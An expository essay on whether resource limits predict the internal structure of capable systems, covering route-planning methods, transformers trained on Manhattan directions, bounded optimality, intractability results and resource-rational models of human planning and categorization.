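# Do Resource Constraints Predict the Internal Structure of Capable AI Systems?

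## What does it mean to predict internal structure from limited resources?

A *resource* is anything a system has a limited amount of, and every system that learns or makes decisions has such limits. A brain has a finite number of connections and a finite energy supply. An artificial neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, has a fixed number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and learns from a finite amount of data. Since the 1950s, economists, psychologists and computer scientists have used such limits to explain how people and machines choose. A more ambitious use is to predict a capable system's internal structure, such as whether it divides into separate parts, plans toward a goal, or relies on many rules of thumb. These predictions also matter in practice, because some arguments about the danger of advanced AI depend on the system planning toward a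 goal.

### One task, three mechanisms

Suppose three systems give directions in a city whose streets form a complete rectangular grid, with two-way traffic and blocks of equal length. The first is a *look-up table* that stores a route for every pair of start and destination. The second follows a rule of thumb: go north or south until level with the destination, then turn toward it. The third has a map and a planner, which computes the lengths of possible routes and picks the shortest. If several routes tie, it picks the one that covers the whole north–south distance first. All three systems give the same directions for every trip, and those directions are always a shortest route.

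On ordinary trips, the three systems have the same *policy*, meaning the mapping from what a system has observed to what it does, so an observer could not tell them apart from a record of those trips. They differ in *internal structure*, the organisation of the mechanism behind the policy. If the city closes a street and announces it, the planner removes the street from its map and finds another route, while the table and the rule keep sending drivers to the barrier. This test works because it uses an input outside those on which the systems agree. If two systems agreed on every possible input, an observer would have to look inside to tell them apart.

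Psychologists ran into this problem with rats. *Place vs. Response Learning*, a history of the research, describes a cross-shaped maze in which rats always started from the same arm and found food in another, with a reflective disc outside the maze as the only landmark. A rat could head for the place the disc marked or simply make the same turn each time, and its runs looked the same either way. To tell which it was doing, some experimenters moved the disc to the opposite side of the room, and others started the rat from the opposite arm. *A general model of hippocampal and dorsal striatal learning and decision making* includes data from such tests on days 8 and 16. Normal rats shifted during training from finding the place to repeating the turn, a change in mechanism that could not be seen in their ordinary runs.

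Neural networks are a closer example. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan. One network learned from shortest routes and another from random walks, and both gave valid directions on about 99% of ordinary trips. The researchers then gave each turn a 10% chance of being replaced by a random legal one. The network trained on shortest routes now completed 8% of its trips validly, while the one trained on random walks completed at least 99%.

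Vafa and colleagues also had the second network give routes between 6,400 random pairs of intersections, and used those routes to reconstruct the street map the network seemed to follow. Some routes contained illegal turns, and the reconstructed map had many impossible streets. They concluded that the network was far from having learned the real map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the inside of the same network and found a faithful map. The network stores intersections in overlapping form, and on unusual trips it sometimes confuses one with another. So the illegal turns came from confusing intersections on an accurate map. A system's failures, like its successes, can mislead us about its internal structure.

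### Modules, heuristics and goals

A *module* is a part of a system that does one kind of job and whose components interact much more with each other than with other parts. A system is modular to the degree that it divides into modules.

A *heuristic* is a rule that takes little computation, works in a limited range of situations, and does not compare the outcomes of possible actions. In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, Altair (2024) gives the example of following the left-hand wall of a maze. If the maze has no loops, this always leads to the end, even though the rule contains no map of the maze.

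*Search*, or planning, means generating candidate actions or plans, predicting their results and choosing among them by some criterion. The predictions need a *world model*, which is internal information that lets the system work out how actions affect the environment. *Goal-directed structure* is a world model, a search process and a represented target that work together to choose actions. Altair's working hypothesis about agents has the same three parts, and he uses "policy" for anything that may or may not have them. *The response strategy and the place strategy in a plus‐maze* (Kosaki, Pearce and McGregor, 2018) describes a related distinction in psychology, at the level of behaviour, between goal-directed action, which responds to how much the expected outcome is worth, and habit, which links a stimulus directly to a response.

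These categories overlap. Modularity concerns how the parts of a system connect, whereas the other two concern how it arrives at a choice, so a planner can be one module among several, and a stock of heuristics can be modular or a tangle. Planners also use heuristics. The standard way to find a shortest route by search, Dijkstra's algorithm, works outward from the start and examines intersections in order of their distance from it. A refinement called A* examines each intersection *u* in order of

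*f*(*u*) = *g*(*u*) + *π*(*u*),

where *g*(*u*) is the distance from the start and *π*(*u*) is a cheap estimate, never too high, of the distance still to go. If *π* is zero everywhere, A* is Dijkstra's algorithm. If *π* is exact, the search looks only at intersections on shortest routes and has almost nothing left to do. Between these ends lies a continuous range of mixtures. The quality of the estimate matters a good deal: as Bast, Delling and colleagues (2015), in *Route Planning in Transportation Networks*, report, straight-line distance divided by top speed gives little or no gain on real roads, and stored distances to a few well-chosen landmarks do much better.

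Human route planning also mixes the categories. Searching every sequence of streets in a large city takes too long, so Griesbauer, Fernandez Velasco and Coutrot (2025) propose in *London taxi drivers exploit neighbourhood boundaries for hierarchical route planning* that drivers plan over clusters of streets. According to the University of York, a related study found that London drivers plan the most difficult areas first and fill in the rest of the route around them, which is a search heuristic.

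The Manhattan network trained on random walks is another mixture, with both a map and what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass. The compass encodes the direction of the destination and raises the scores of legal moves that lead that way. When they removed it, the network still made legal moves but had great trouble reaching distant destinations. The compass is a heuristic by the definitions above, since it favours moves by their direction without comparing routes, but it works alongside a world model. The network trained on shortest routes also has a compass, but not much of a map. Predicting only "planner" or "rules of thumb" would therefore miss most of what distinguishes these two networks.

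### Limits on training and limits on the finished system

Some resource constraints apply to training, chiefly limits on the amount of data and the number of training steps, and these affect which mechanisms a learner can find. Others apply to the finished system and affect which mechanisms can fit into it. These are limits on its parameters or memory, connections, energy use, running time, and the number of steps it can take one after another. In a transformer, for example, the number of layers caps the serial steps behind each output.

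These limits trade off sharply in route-planning software. Engineers may prepare data for hours on a large machine, but each query then has to be fast. Bast and colleagues compared methods on the road network of Western Europe, with 18 million intersections and 42.5 million road segments. Every method in the table below gives exact travel times.

| Method | Memory (GiB) | Preparation | Intersections examined per query | Time per query |
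|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dijkstra's algorithm | 0.4 | none | 9,326,696 | 2.2 seconds |
| Arc flags (marks on roads that tell the search which to skip) | 0.6 | 20 minutes | 2,646 | 408 microseconds |
| Contraction hierarchies (added shortcuts past minor intersections) | 0.4 | 5 minutes | 280 | 110 microseconds |
| CHASE (shortcuts and marks together) | 0.6 | 30 minutes | 28 | 5.76 microseconds |
| Hub labels (stored lists of distances, no search of the map) | 18.8 | 37 minutes | none | 0.56 microseconds |
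| Full look-up table | 1,208,358.7 | 145.5 hours | none | 0.06 microseconds |

Nobody has built the full table, so its query time is an estimate based on the time of a single memory access, and a machine with over a petabyte of memory would probably be slower. The same answers can take two seconds and require less than half a gigabyte of memory, or take well under a microsecond and require more than a million gigabytes.

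A neural network has to learn the map from data, so its training data are a limit too. In the Manhattan experiments, that limit made more difference than size. Two of the networks had the same 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. In the one trained on random walks, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read off the taxi's current position for 99.6% of intersections. In the one trained on slightly varied shortest routes, they could do so for only 17.1%. The random-walk network also had more training data (4.7 billion tokens, or units of text, against 1.7 billion), so the comparison does not separate the kind of data from the amount. But parameter count alone could not have predicted that only one of the two would form a map. Cutting the network's width from 1,600 to 384 dimensions left the map in place, with position readable for 99.7% of intersections. The narrower network formed its representation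 of position at later layers, and Beckmann and colleagues suggest that it makes up for the lost width by spreading the computation over more layers.

A limit can be a hard cap, as memory usually is, or a penalty that the designer puts on using more of a resource. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) describes a network that starts with more connections than it needs. Penalties on wiring and running time determine how many it ends up using.

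### From bounded rationality to a prediction

The idea of treating a decision-maker's own limits as part of the problem goes back to the American social scientist Herbert Simon. Economic theory at the time assumed that people could rank every outcome and compute the best choice. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon wanted to replace this assumption with a model of behaviour that fits the information and computing power organisms actually have. He argued that a limit on computation, though internal to the decision-maker, constrains choice just as an animal's top running speed does. He soon called this approach *bounded rationality*.

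His best-known example is *satisficing*, which means examining options one at a time and taking the first that reaches a set threshold, called the aspiration level. A house seller who has settled on $15,000 accepts the first offer of at least that much. Simon also tried the idea on chess, where eight moves by each side allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations. By looking only for clearly won positions, he had to examine fewer than 100 continuations in each of two test positions. Unlike the economist Milton Friedman, Simon cared about the procedure itself. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* recounts, Friedman's method allowed economists to model people *as if* they maximised utility, however they actually made decisions.

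To get from a limit to a prediction about structure takes a further argument, which has three steps:

1. The limit binds: it rules out mechanisms that would otherwise be among the best.
2. The learner comes close to the best performance that the limit allows. (In the extreme case it reaches *bounded optimality*, the property of being the best program that a given machine can run in a given environment.)
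3. All the mechanisms that come this close share a structure.

Let *V*(*p*) be the performance of a program *p*, *c*(*p*) the amount of the resource it uses, *R* the limit, and *V*\* the best performance of any program with *c*(*p*) ≤ *R*. Step 2 is the claim that the learned program's performance is within some margin *ε* of *V*\*. Step 3 is the claim that every program with *c*(*p*) ≤ *R* and *V*(*p*) ≥ *V*\* − *ε* has structure *S*. It follows that the learned program has *S*. Much of the difficulty is that both steps must use the same margin. A larger *ε* makes step 2 easier to satisfy but step 3 harder, because step 3 then has to hold for more programs.

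The road data give a case where resource limits predict structure. A limit of one gibibyte of memory and one millisecond per query rules out the full table, Dijkstra's algorithm and hub labels. The remaining methods listed above all search a map using precomputed information. This prediction covers only the methods that engineers have invented so far, and it fails if the memory limit rises to 20 gibibytes, because hub labels then qualify and they do not search the map at all.

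Step 1 fails when the limit is too loose for the task. Manhattan has 4,580 intersections in the data of Vafa and colleagues, so a table of the next turn for every pair of current position and destination needs about 21 million entries, or about 21 megabytes at one byte each. This table fits easily within the one-gibibyte limit, which the European table exceeds by a factor of about a million.

Step 2 fails when the learner ends up with a much worse solution than its resources allow. Simon warned that the approximations organisms use may not be the best even at their own level of computing power. Beckmann and colleagues' networks give a small example. The wide network trained on random walks is large enough to contain the narrow one, yet it reached its destination in only 63.1% of trips with forced detours, while the narrow one did so in 77.5%.

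Step 3 fails when very different mechanisms do about equally well. Bast and colleagues found no single best technique for planning road routes, because many methods each win on some combination of memory, preparation time and speed. Altair concedes that a whole class of policies may perform perfectly without agent structure, although he suspects that some version of the link from performance to structure holds. Satisficing makes prediction harder still, because when several options are good enough, the choice depends on the order in which the chooser examines them. Simon noted this in the 1953 draft of his paper and said he had no theory of that order. By analogy, if training stops at the first network that performs well enough, the network's structure may depend as much on the path training took as on any resource limit.

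Two recent papers offer reasons to expect similar solutions anyway. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) points out that many network designs can approximate any function and so could solve a task with any algorithm, which leaves it unclear why they would ever use the brain's. It answers that networks probably have a built-in bias toward simple solutions, which researchers understand poorly. Such a bias would come from how networks learn, not from the resource limit, but it would help prediction because it could narrow the possible mechanisms even where the limit leaves many open.

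*The Information-Theoretic Imperative* (2025) takes similarities between brains and artificial networks as a sign that a shared constraint selects how both represent images. It points out that evolution shaped brains under tight energy budgets, whereas gradient-based training shapes artificial networks with abundant computing power, yet both come to represent images in measurably similar ways. The similarity could instead arise because both learn from similar images and solve similar recognition tasks. The paper responds to this objection by arguing that brains and networks reach the solution by profoundly different routes. That difference makes the similarity less likely to be an accident of one training method, but it doesn't rule out the alternative explanation, because the same data can lead very different learners to similar representations.

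## What does bounded optimality say about the best program for a machine?

The argument from resource limits to internal structure depends on a learner coming close to the best performance its limits allow. Russell and Subramanian (1995) defined that standard exactly in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. They thought AI research had been aiming at a kind of rationality that no real machine could have, and they wanted a target that a real machine could achieve.

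### Choosing a program

Their definition starts with a machine *M*, which runs a program one time step at a time and can carry out only so many instructions in each step. At every step the program receives an observation, updates its memory and puts out an action, or no action if it is still computing. Running program *l* on *M* therefore produces a policy, written Agent(*l*, *M*), and this policy includes the delays. The environment *E* responds to the actions, and a utility function *U* gives the resulting history a score, *V*. The bounded-optimal program is the one with the highest score among all the programs *l* that *M* can run:

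*l*\* = argmax *V*(Agent(*l*, *M*), *E*, *U*).

If the designer does not know which environment the machine will face, *V* is the average over the possible environments, weighted by their probabilities.

A finite machine can run only finitely many programs, so at least one of them must have the highest score. Russell and Subramanian give the example of a chess computer with 8 megabytes of memory. Its memory holds 2²⁶ bits (about 67 million), so the number of programs it can hold has about 20 million digits. Far fewer programs play legal chess, but at least one must have the best expected result under tournament conditions, although nobody knows which.

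The utility function scores the system from outside. A program may represent this function but does not have to, so the best program for winning at chess need not represent winning as a goal. Its parts also need not all work toward the same end. Livnat and Pippenger (2006) conclude in *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents* that conflict can arise inside a system designed for a single purpose.

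### Other standards of rationality

Russell and Subramanian compared bounded optimality with three other standards, and chess shows how they differ. A *perfectly rational* player makes the move with the highest expected utility at every instant, given what it has observed. Working out that move takes time, so no such player exists outside trivial environments. A *calculatively rational* program eventually finds the move that was best when it started computing. In chess this may take 10⁵⁰ times too long, so the program would lose on time even though its reasoning is correct.

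*Metalevel rationality*, which the statistician I. J. Good called type II rationality in 1971, takes into account the resources that thinking uses. For each decision, the program picks the combination of computations and move that gives the best result. But choosing what to think about is itself a computation, and often a harder one than choosing the move. In *Defining Intelligence*, Russell (2017) reports very good results from a rough version, which controls a game program's search by favouring the computations that he expects to improve the final decision fastest. Making these estimates also takes time, though, and nothing guarantees that it is the best use of that time.

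Bounded optimality avoids this regress because the optimising happens once, over whole programs, before the machine starts to act. The best program may plan, reason about its own reasoning, or do neither. Russell argues that rational action makes no sense for a bounded system, because nobody can say what the system should do when it cannot calculate what it should do. He says we can only ask which configuration does best on average.

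### A rule of thumb against a search

Suppose a machine has to classify items as they arrive, and it misses any item that arrives while it is busy. Its score is the share of all arriving items that it classifies correctly. It can run a rule of thumb that takes 1 second and is right 80% of the time, or a search that takes 4 seconds and is right 95% of the time. If an item arrives every second, the rule processes every item and scores 0.80, while the search processes one in four and scores 0.95/4, or about 0.24. If an item arrives every 5 seconds, both programs process every item, so the search scores 0.95 and the rule still scores 0.80.

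The search becomes the better program once items arrive at least 4 seconds apart, because it can then finish one item before the next arrives. On a machine four times as fast, the search takes 1 second and is better even when an item arrives every second. The best structure therefore depends on both the machine and the environment.

More memory can also change which program is best. If an item arrives every 3 seconds and the original machine can hold one waiting item, the search gets to three items in four and scores about 0.71, still less than the rule. A program that searches on two items and uses the rule on the third takes 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 seconds, exactly the time in which three items arrive, and scores 0.90. The best of these programs therefore combines the search and the rule, with a schedule for switching between them.

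Russell and Subramanian cite a result from game theory in which a memory limit changes the best way to play. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, though both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. If players without limits repeat the game a fixed number of times, constant betrayal is the only equilibrium. Neyman proved in 1985 that an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists when the players are finite automata, programs with a fixed number of internal states, and that number is less than exponential in the number of rounds.

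### Sorting mail against an uncertain deadline

The main example in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* is a machine that reads the zip codes on letters and sends each letter to a bin. It has to choose a bin, or reject the letter, before the next one arrives. Russell and Subramanian describe each reading procedure, such as a neural network of a certain size, only by its running time *t* and its quality *q*, the expected score of the action it recommends. A program is a sequence of these procedures. When time is up, the machine acts on the answer from the finished procedure with the highest *q*.

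For this class of programs, they work out the best form under three kinds of time pressure. If the deadline is known, the best program is the single procedure with the highest quality among those that finish in time. If the result loses a constant amount of value *c* for every second it takes, the best program is the single procedure with the highest *q* − *ct*, where *q* is its quality and *t* its running time. If the machine cannot predict the deadline but can detect it when it comes, a sequence of procedures that runs from quick and rough to slow and accurate can beat any single procedure.

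The earlier rule and search show why. Suppose the next item is equally likely to arrive after 2 seconds or after 6. The rule alone scores 0.80, and the search alone, which finishes only in the longer case, scores 0.475. Running the rule and then the search takes 5 seconds, so the machine has the rule's answer in the short case and the search's answer in the long one, and scores 0.875 on average. Uncertainty about time is a reason to expect both mechanisms in one system.

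Russell and Subramanian also give an algorithm that finds the best sequence for any known distribution of deadlines by building longer sequences from shorter ones. They tested it on a simulated sorter with 40 networks that took 1 to 40 seconds to run. They assumed that accuracy after *t* seconds is 1 − *e*^(−0.9*t*), which gives about 59% after 1 second and 99% after 5. The best sequence and the best single network both scored highest at about six letters a minute, where the sequence scored about 7% higher with no extra computing power. As arrival times became more variable, the sequence outperformed the single network, and its score barely changed.

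The 7% is an illustration that depends on the chosen accuracy curve, not a measurement of a real sorter. The proofs cover only the choice and order of the boxes, regardless of what is inside them, and assume that no box can use another's partial results.

### Optimal up to a faster machine

Russell and Subramanian expected the exact optimum to be hard to reach once the range of possible programs grows. They therefore defined a looser standard, *asymptotic bounded optimality*. The idea comes from the study of algorithms, where researchers ask how running time grows with the size of a problem and ignore constant factors. Let *W*(*l*, *M*, *n*) be the lowest score that program *l* gets on machine *M* in any environment of complexity *n*. Program *l* meets the standard if constants *k* and *n*₀ exist such that, for every program *l*′ and every *n* > *n*₀,

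*W*(*l*, *kM*, *n*) ≥ *W*(*l*′, *M*, *n*),

where *kM* is the same machine made *k* times faster. In other words, the program needs only a faster machine to do at least as well as any rival, however complex the environment becomes. Other versions of the standard allow *k* times more memory, or compare average scores.

This slack lets more programs qualify, which makes their structure harder to predict. When an item arrives every second, the search scores far below the rule on the original machine. It still qualifies under the average-score version with *k* = 4, because it scores 0.95 on a machine four times as fast. When an item arrives every 5 seconds, a faster machine doesn't help the rule qualify, because the rule scores at most 0.80 at any speed. The looser standard therefore favours slow, accurate mechanisms over quick, rough ones, and a prediction based on it could miss a rule of thumb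 that scores best on the actual hardware.

The looser standard also makes room for one program that suits any deadline. Russell and Subramanian call it universal and build it in four steps:

1. Choose a time *τ* shorter than the running time of any procedure.
2. For each of the deadlines *τ*, 2*τ*, 4*τ*, 8*τ* and so on, find the best program for that fixed deadline.
3. Run these programs one after another, starting with the shortest deadline, and keep the best answer so far.
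4. When the real deadline arrives, act on that answer.

In their example, three procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers of quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. With *τ* = 1, the deadlines are 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds. No procedure finishes within 1 second, the first is best for 2 and 4 seconds, and the third is best for 8. The universal program therefore runs the first procedure twice and then the third. This takes 11 seconds, or 2.75 on a machine four times as fast, and gives an answer of quality 0.7. By comparison, a program designed for deadlines spread evenly between 0 and 10 seconds runs the first procedure and then the second, and needs 7 seconds on the original machine to reach a quality of 0.5.

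The factor of four comes from doubling the deadlines. For any moment *t*, the first deadline no earlier than *t* is less than 2*t*. The programs up to and including the one with that deadline together take less than twice the deadline, and so less than 4*t*. A machine four times as fast finishes them before *t*, with an answer at least as good as any program could have produced by *t* on the original machine.

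If an answer loses value at a steady rate as time passes and there is no deadline, the universal program needs another way to decide when to stop. Russell and Subramanian give it an aspiration level, as in Simon's satisficing. It stops at the first answer that matches the quality reached by the best program for that rate of loss.

The universal program is only one way to meet the standard, and the proof gives no reason to think that other programs that meet it have a similar structure. But Russell and Subramanian speculate that good designs stay much the same over a fairly wide range of machine speeds and sizes. The exceptions are machines so small that a slight change alters the best design, and machines powerful enough to compute the best action outright. If they are right, a prediction about one machine would apply to similar ones.

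### Ties, tables and the choice of tasks

Russell describes the best program as one program or a small class of equivalent ones. Lieder and Griffiths (2020) apply the theory to psychology in *Resource-rational analysis* and write that it uniquely identifies how people should think. But very different programs can tie, as the three procedures above show. With deadlines spread evenly between 0 and 10 seconds, the second procedure alone finishes in time on half of all occasions and scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Running the first procedure and then the second scores 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5, which is also 0.25. The two programs give different answers whenever the deadline falls between 2 and 7 seconds.

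Raising the first procedure's quality from 0.2 to 0.21 breaks this tie, but other ties are more robust. Adding the third procedure to the end of the sequence doesn't change the score, because it would finish after 14 seconds, later than any possible deadline. If spare memory carries no penalty, some of the best programs contain machinery that never affects an action. A prediction about structure can then cover only the parts that affect the score.

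The best program may also be a look-up table, because the definition puts no condition on how a program works inside. A machine with plenty of memory and little time can do best by storing its answers, as the fastest methods for road routes do. Manhattan's 21-megabyte table of next turns would not fit on the 8-megabyte chess computer, but it would fit easily on a modern phone. Tables become less attractive as tasks grow. A table of routes grows with the square of the number of intersections, while a street map grows roughly in proportion to that number, so in a large enough city the table exceeds any fixed multiple of the map's size.

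Even where no table fits, the best program may be hard to understand. The philosopher Daniel Dennett considered how a philosophy department should choose its doctoral students. Russell and Subramanian report, and agree with, his conclusion that the best procedure may be "neither elegant nor illuminating".

The computer scientist Sanmay Das points out that bounded optimality also depends on the set of problems a system should expect, and that there is no obvious criterion for choosing them. In the example of the rule and the search, suppose that some environments deliver an item every second and the rest every 5 seconds. The search has the higher average score if less than about 21% of the environments are fast, and above that the rule does. A program that first measures the arrival rate and then picks between the two scores higher than either, provided the machine has room for it. Whether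 we predict a rule, a search or a mixture can therefore depend on which tasks we assume the system will face.

### Is the best program too hard to find?

Das adds that designing a bounded-optimal system is itself intractable, meaning that the computation needed grows far too fast with the size of the problem. The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her colleagues have developed this objection in detail. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2020), which she co-wrote, starts from a set of situations, a score for each action in each situation, and a class of permitted architectures. The problem is to find an architecture whose average score reaches a threshold and whose resource use stays within a limit. The argument from resource limits to structure assumes that a learner has solved a problem of this form.

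Rich and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard for three classes of architecture: toolboxes of simple heuristics, minds made entirely of specialised modules, and systems that trade the quality of a decision against the amount of computation it takes. A fast method for solving every case of an NP-hard problem would also solve a large family of other difficult problems, including many kinds of scheduling. Nobody knows such a method, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The proof starts from a known NP-hard puzzle, in which the solver is given a list of three-element sets and has to pick some of them so that every element appears exactly once. Rich and colleagues show how to turn any case of this puzzle quickly into a case of the architecture problem, so a fast way of finding architectures would also solve the puzzle quickly.

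The one exception is an architecture that tries every option and picks the best. It is easy to find because it needs only a short, fixed program, but it takes impossibly long to run on large problems. Tuned heuristics and modules take little computation to run but are hard to find in the worst case. Limits on training can therefore favour different structures from limits on the finished system.

Lieder and Griffiths, quoted by Rich and colleagues, answer that people need not solve the optimisation problem themselves because evolution has already solved it for most decisions. Rich and colleagues respond that evolution is a randomised search and that such searches face the same limits. Lewis, Howes and Singh (2014), in *Computational Rationality*, treat optimisation as a tool for the theorist, who computes the best program and compares it with people's behaviour without claiming that people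 compute it. Van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2018), in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of 'as if'-explanations*, doubt that saying minds only behave "as if" they optimised resolves the problem. An "as if" claim is not enough to predict structure, because some actual process has to bring the system near the optimum.

Another reply is that a nearly optimal program is good enough. Suppose a learner in the mail-sorting model finds procedures within *ε* of the best for their running times and estimates each one's quality to within *δ*. Russell and Subramanian prove that the resulting program falls short of the optimum by at most *ε* + 2*δ*. For some kinds of procedure, the number of training examples needed to make this very likely grows only polynomially.

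Outside such special cases, the reply is weaker. The threshold in Rich and colleagues' problem can be far below the maximum score, so the problem includes the search for systems that are merely good enough. Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2012), in *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations*, argue that invoking heuristics does not rescue an intractable theory of what the mind computes, and that researchers should revise the theory instead. Asymptotic optimality does not remove the difficulty either, because the universal program is built from a good program for each fixed deadline, and someone still has to find those programs. The faster machine only makes up for not knowing the deadline.

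However, NP-hardness concerns methods that must work in every possible case, and a real learner meets only some cases. Rich and colleagues suggest that the world may be "friendly", meaning that it tends to present solvable tasks. They would bet that evolution did only part of the work and left minds able to configure their own strategies. We therefore have to check task by task whether a learner comes near the optimum, which requires knowing the optimum or at least a bound on it. Russell and Subramanian's algorithm computes the optimum for a mail sorter with 40 networks, but nobody knows the optimum for chess on an 8-megabyte computer.

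## Do resource limits explain the structure of human thinking?

Bounded optimality describes the best program for a machine whose limits the designer knows. Psychologists study the human mind without being able to read its program directly, and they have learned its limits only in part through experiments. *Resource rationality* is the hypothesis that minds make near-optimal use of their limited computational resources. If it is true, psychologists can work out which mechanisms would make good use of a brain's resources and then look for those mechanisms in people.

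Lieder and Griffiths turned this hypothesis into a method, *resource-rational analysis*. Different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, so they narrow the candidates by assuming that people use their resources well. They treat this assumption as a tool for building models and say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are.

### From a limit to a mechanism

For a single decision, the method looks for the procedure

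*h*\* = argmax [E(*u*) − E(*cost*)],

where *h* ranges over the procedures that the brain can carry out, *u* is the value of the result, and *cost* is the value of the time and mental resources that the procedure uses. The cost depends on what those resources could have earned on later decisions.

The analysis has five steps. It can be applied, for example, to an experiment in which people judge whether more dots on a screen are moving left or right, working at their own pace over many rounds to earn points.

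1. Describe the problem and its solution. Here, the problem is to earn as many points per second as possible.
2. Propose a class of procedures that the mind might use, and what they cost. The mind might add up noisy evidence until one direction leads by some threshold, which takes time.
3. Find the best procedure in this class. A low threshold gives quick, careless answers and a high one gives slow, accurate answers. Somewhere between them is the threshold that earns the most points per second.
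4. Compare the result with people. In this case, Lieder and Griffiths report, people gather more evidence than the best threshold requires.
5. Revise the problem or the assumed procedures and costs, then repeat. Stop if the assumptions are already realistic enough.

The misfit in the dots experiment has several possible explanations. People may care about being right as well as about points, which would change step 1. They may be unable to set the threshold precisely, which would change step 2. Or they may fall well short of the optimum.

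*Closing the Loop in Cognitive Science* (Fleig-Goldstein, 2026) traces a longer series of revisions in research on how people categorize things. An ideal learner who meets a new insect would consider every way of grouping the insects seen so far. Ten insects can be grouped in 115,975 ways and twenty in about 52 trillion, so no brain can do this for long. Sanborn and colleagues therefore tried programs that carry forward only a limited number of candidate groupings, picked at random in proportion to their probability. A program that kept 100 candidates came close to the ideal learner, but a program that kept one matched people best.

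The one-candidate program also made two of the mistakes that people make. Its answers depended on the order in which it received the objects, and how often it chose each grouping roughly matched the probability that the grouping was right. An ideal learner would always choose the most probable grouping.

This success raised the question of why people would keep only one candidate if they are near the optimum, since the philosopher Thomas Icard found in simulations that ten did better than fewer. Icard tentatively suggests that a second candidate adds very little, so it is worth keeping only if the resources it uses are worth less than 1–2% of the difference in payoff between a right and a wrong prediction. That people keep only one therefore suggests that a second uses resources worth at least that much. This gives an estimate of a limit that nobody had measured, but it depends on the assumption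 that people are near the optimum.

### How many systems is it worth having?

Dual-process theories in psychology divide thinking between a fast, error-prone system and a slow, accurate one. In *When Does Bounded-Optimal Metareasoning Favor Few Cognitive Systems?*, Milli, Lieder and Griffiths (2017) asked how many systems a bounded-optimal mind should have and what they should be like. A mind could save effort by choosing among a few systems that each do a different amount of thinking, instead of working out the best amount for every decision, as metalevel rationality requires.

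An example with invented numbers shows the trade-off. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, 6 or 20 points, each equally often, and a wrong answer is worth nothing. The table gives the expected score of three systems after deducting points for thinking.

| System | Accuracy | Cost | 1 point at stake | 6 points at stake | 20 points at stake | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 80% | 0 | 0.80 | 4.80 | 16.00 | 7.20 |
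| Medium | 90% | 0.5 | 0.40 | 4.90 | 17.50 | 7.60 |
| Slow | 95% | 1 | −0.05 | 4.70 | 18.00 | 7.55 |

A mind with room for only one system should have the medium one. If it has room for two, it should have the fast and the slow, and use the slow one only when 20 points are at stake, which raises the average to 7.87. Having all three raises it only to 7.90. Two systems are best if having to choose among systems subtracts 0.1 points for each system beyond the first, but one is best if it subtracts 0.3. If 20 points are always at stake, the slow system alone is enough.

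Milli and colleagues studied the question in two simulated settings, a single choice between two options and a series of decisions with uncertain results. The best number of systems depended on how much the environment varied and how many resources it took to choose among systems. Whenever two systems were best, one was fast and error-prone and the other slow and accurate. Milli, Lieder and Griffiths (2021) add in *A Rational Reinterpretation of Dual Process Theories* that, under a plausible range of conditions, the best pair is one system that does not deliberate at all and one that does.

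A limit on computation is therefore not enough to predict that people have two systems. We would also have to measure how much their decisions vary and how hard it is for them to tell which system a decision calls for. Psychologists had proposed two systems long before this work, so the work explains a structure they already believed in.

### Where people divide a task

People also divide large tasks into smaller ones. Someone walking to an unfamiliar post office may first head for a café they know and plan the rest from there. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2022) uses the cost of planning to derive the best places to divide a task.

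Knowing a good halfway point can greatly reduce the amount of search. If a route has eight steps with three options at each, an exhaustive search has to consider 3⁸ = 6,561 sequences. A planner that knows a good halfway point can search for two four-step routes instead, which means considering 2 × 3⁴ = 162 sequences.

In the model of Correa and colleagues, planning a route from place *s* to subgoal *z* has the value

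*R*(*s*, *z*) = −E(number of steps + search time).

For each trip, the planner picks the chain of subgoals with the highest total value. The best set of subgoals is the one with the highest average value over all the trips someone might make. So the model predicts one part of the planner's internal structure, namely which places it should treat as subgoals.

The prediction depends on how the planner searches. Correa and colleagues compared three methods. Breadth-first search works outward from the start, like Dijkstra's algorithm. Iterative deepening tries all routes up to a certain length, then starts again with a higher limit until it reaches the goal. A random walk moves to a random neighbour at each step. In a simple grid, adding a halfway subgoal meant less computation for the first two methods but more for the random walk, because a random walker may well reach the goal without passing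 through the halfway point.

Earlier experiments had mostly used maps with an obvious bottleneck, where nearly every theory predicts the same subgoals. Correa and colleagues compared the theories on all 11,117 possible connected maps with eight places and picked 30 at random for an experiment. Each participant made 30 longer trips on one map, mixed with short trips that evened out how often they visited each place. The screen showed the places in random order around a circle and, during a trip, only the connections from the current place. Afterwards, participants said which places they would use as subgoals. The analysis covered 806 people and excluded another 146 whose routes were too long.

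In one rival theory, subgoals come from the division that gives the shortest description of the best routes, which saves storage instead of search time. In another, they come from clusters of closely connected places. The table shows how much each model improved on random guessing when participants named a subgoal directly. Higher numbers mean a better fit.

| Model | Improvement in fit (likelihood-ratio statistic) |
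|---|---|
| Betweenness (a rule of thumb) | 5,598 |
| Planning cost, iterative deepening | 5,183 |
| Planning cost, breadth-first search | 4,413 |
| Shortest description | 3,930 |
| Clusters | 3,679 |
| Planning cost, random walk | 687 |

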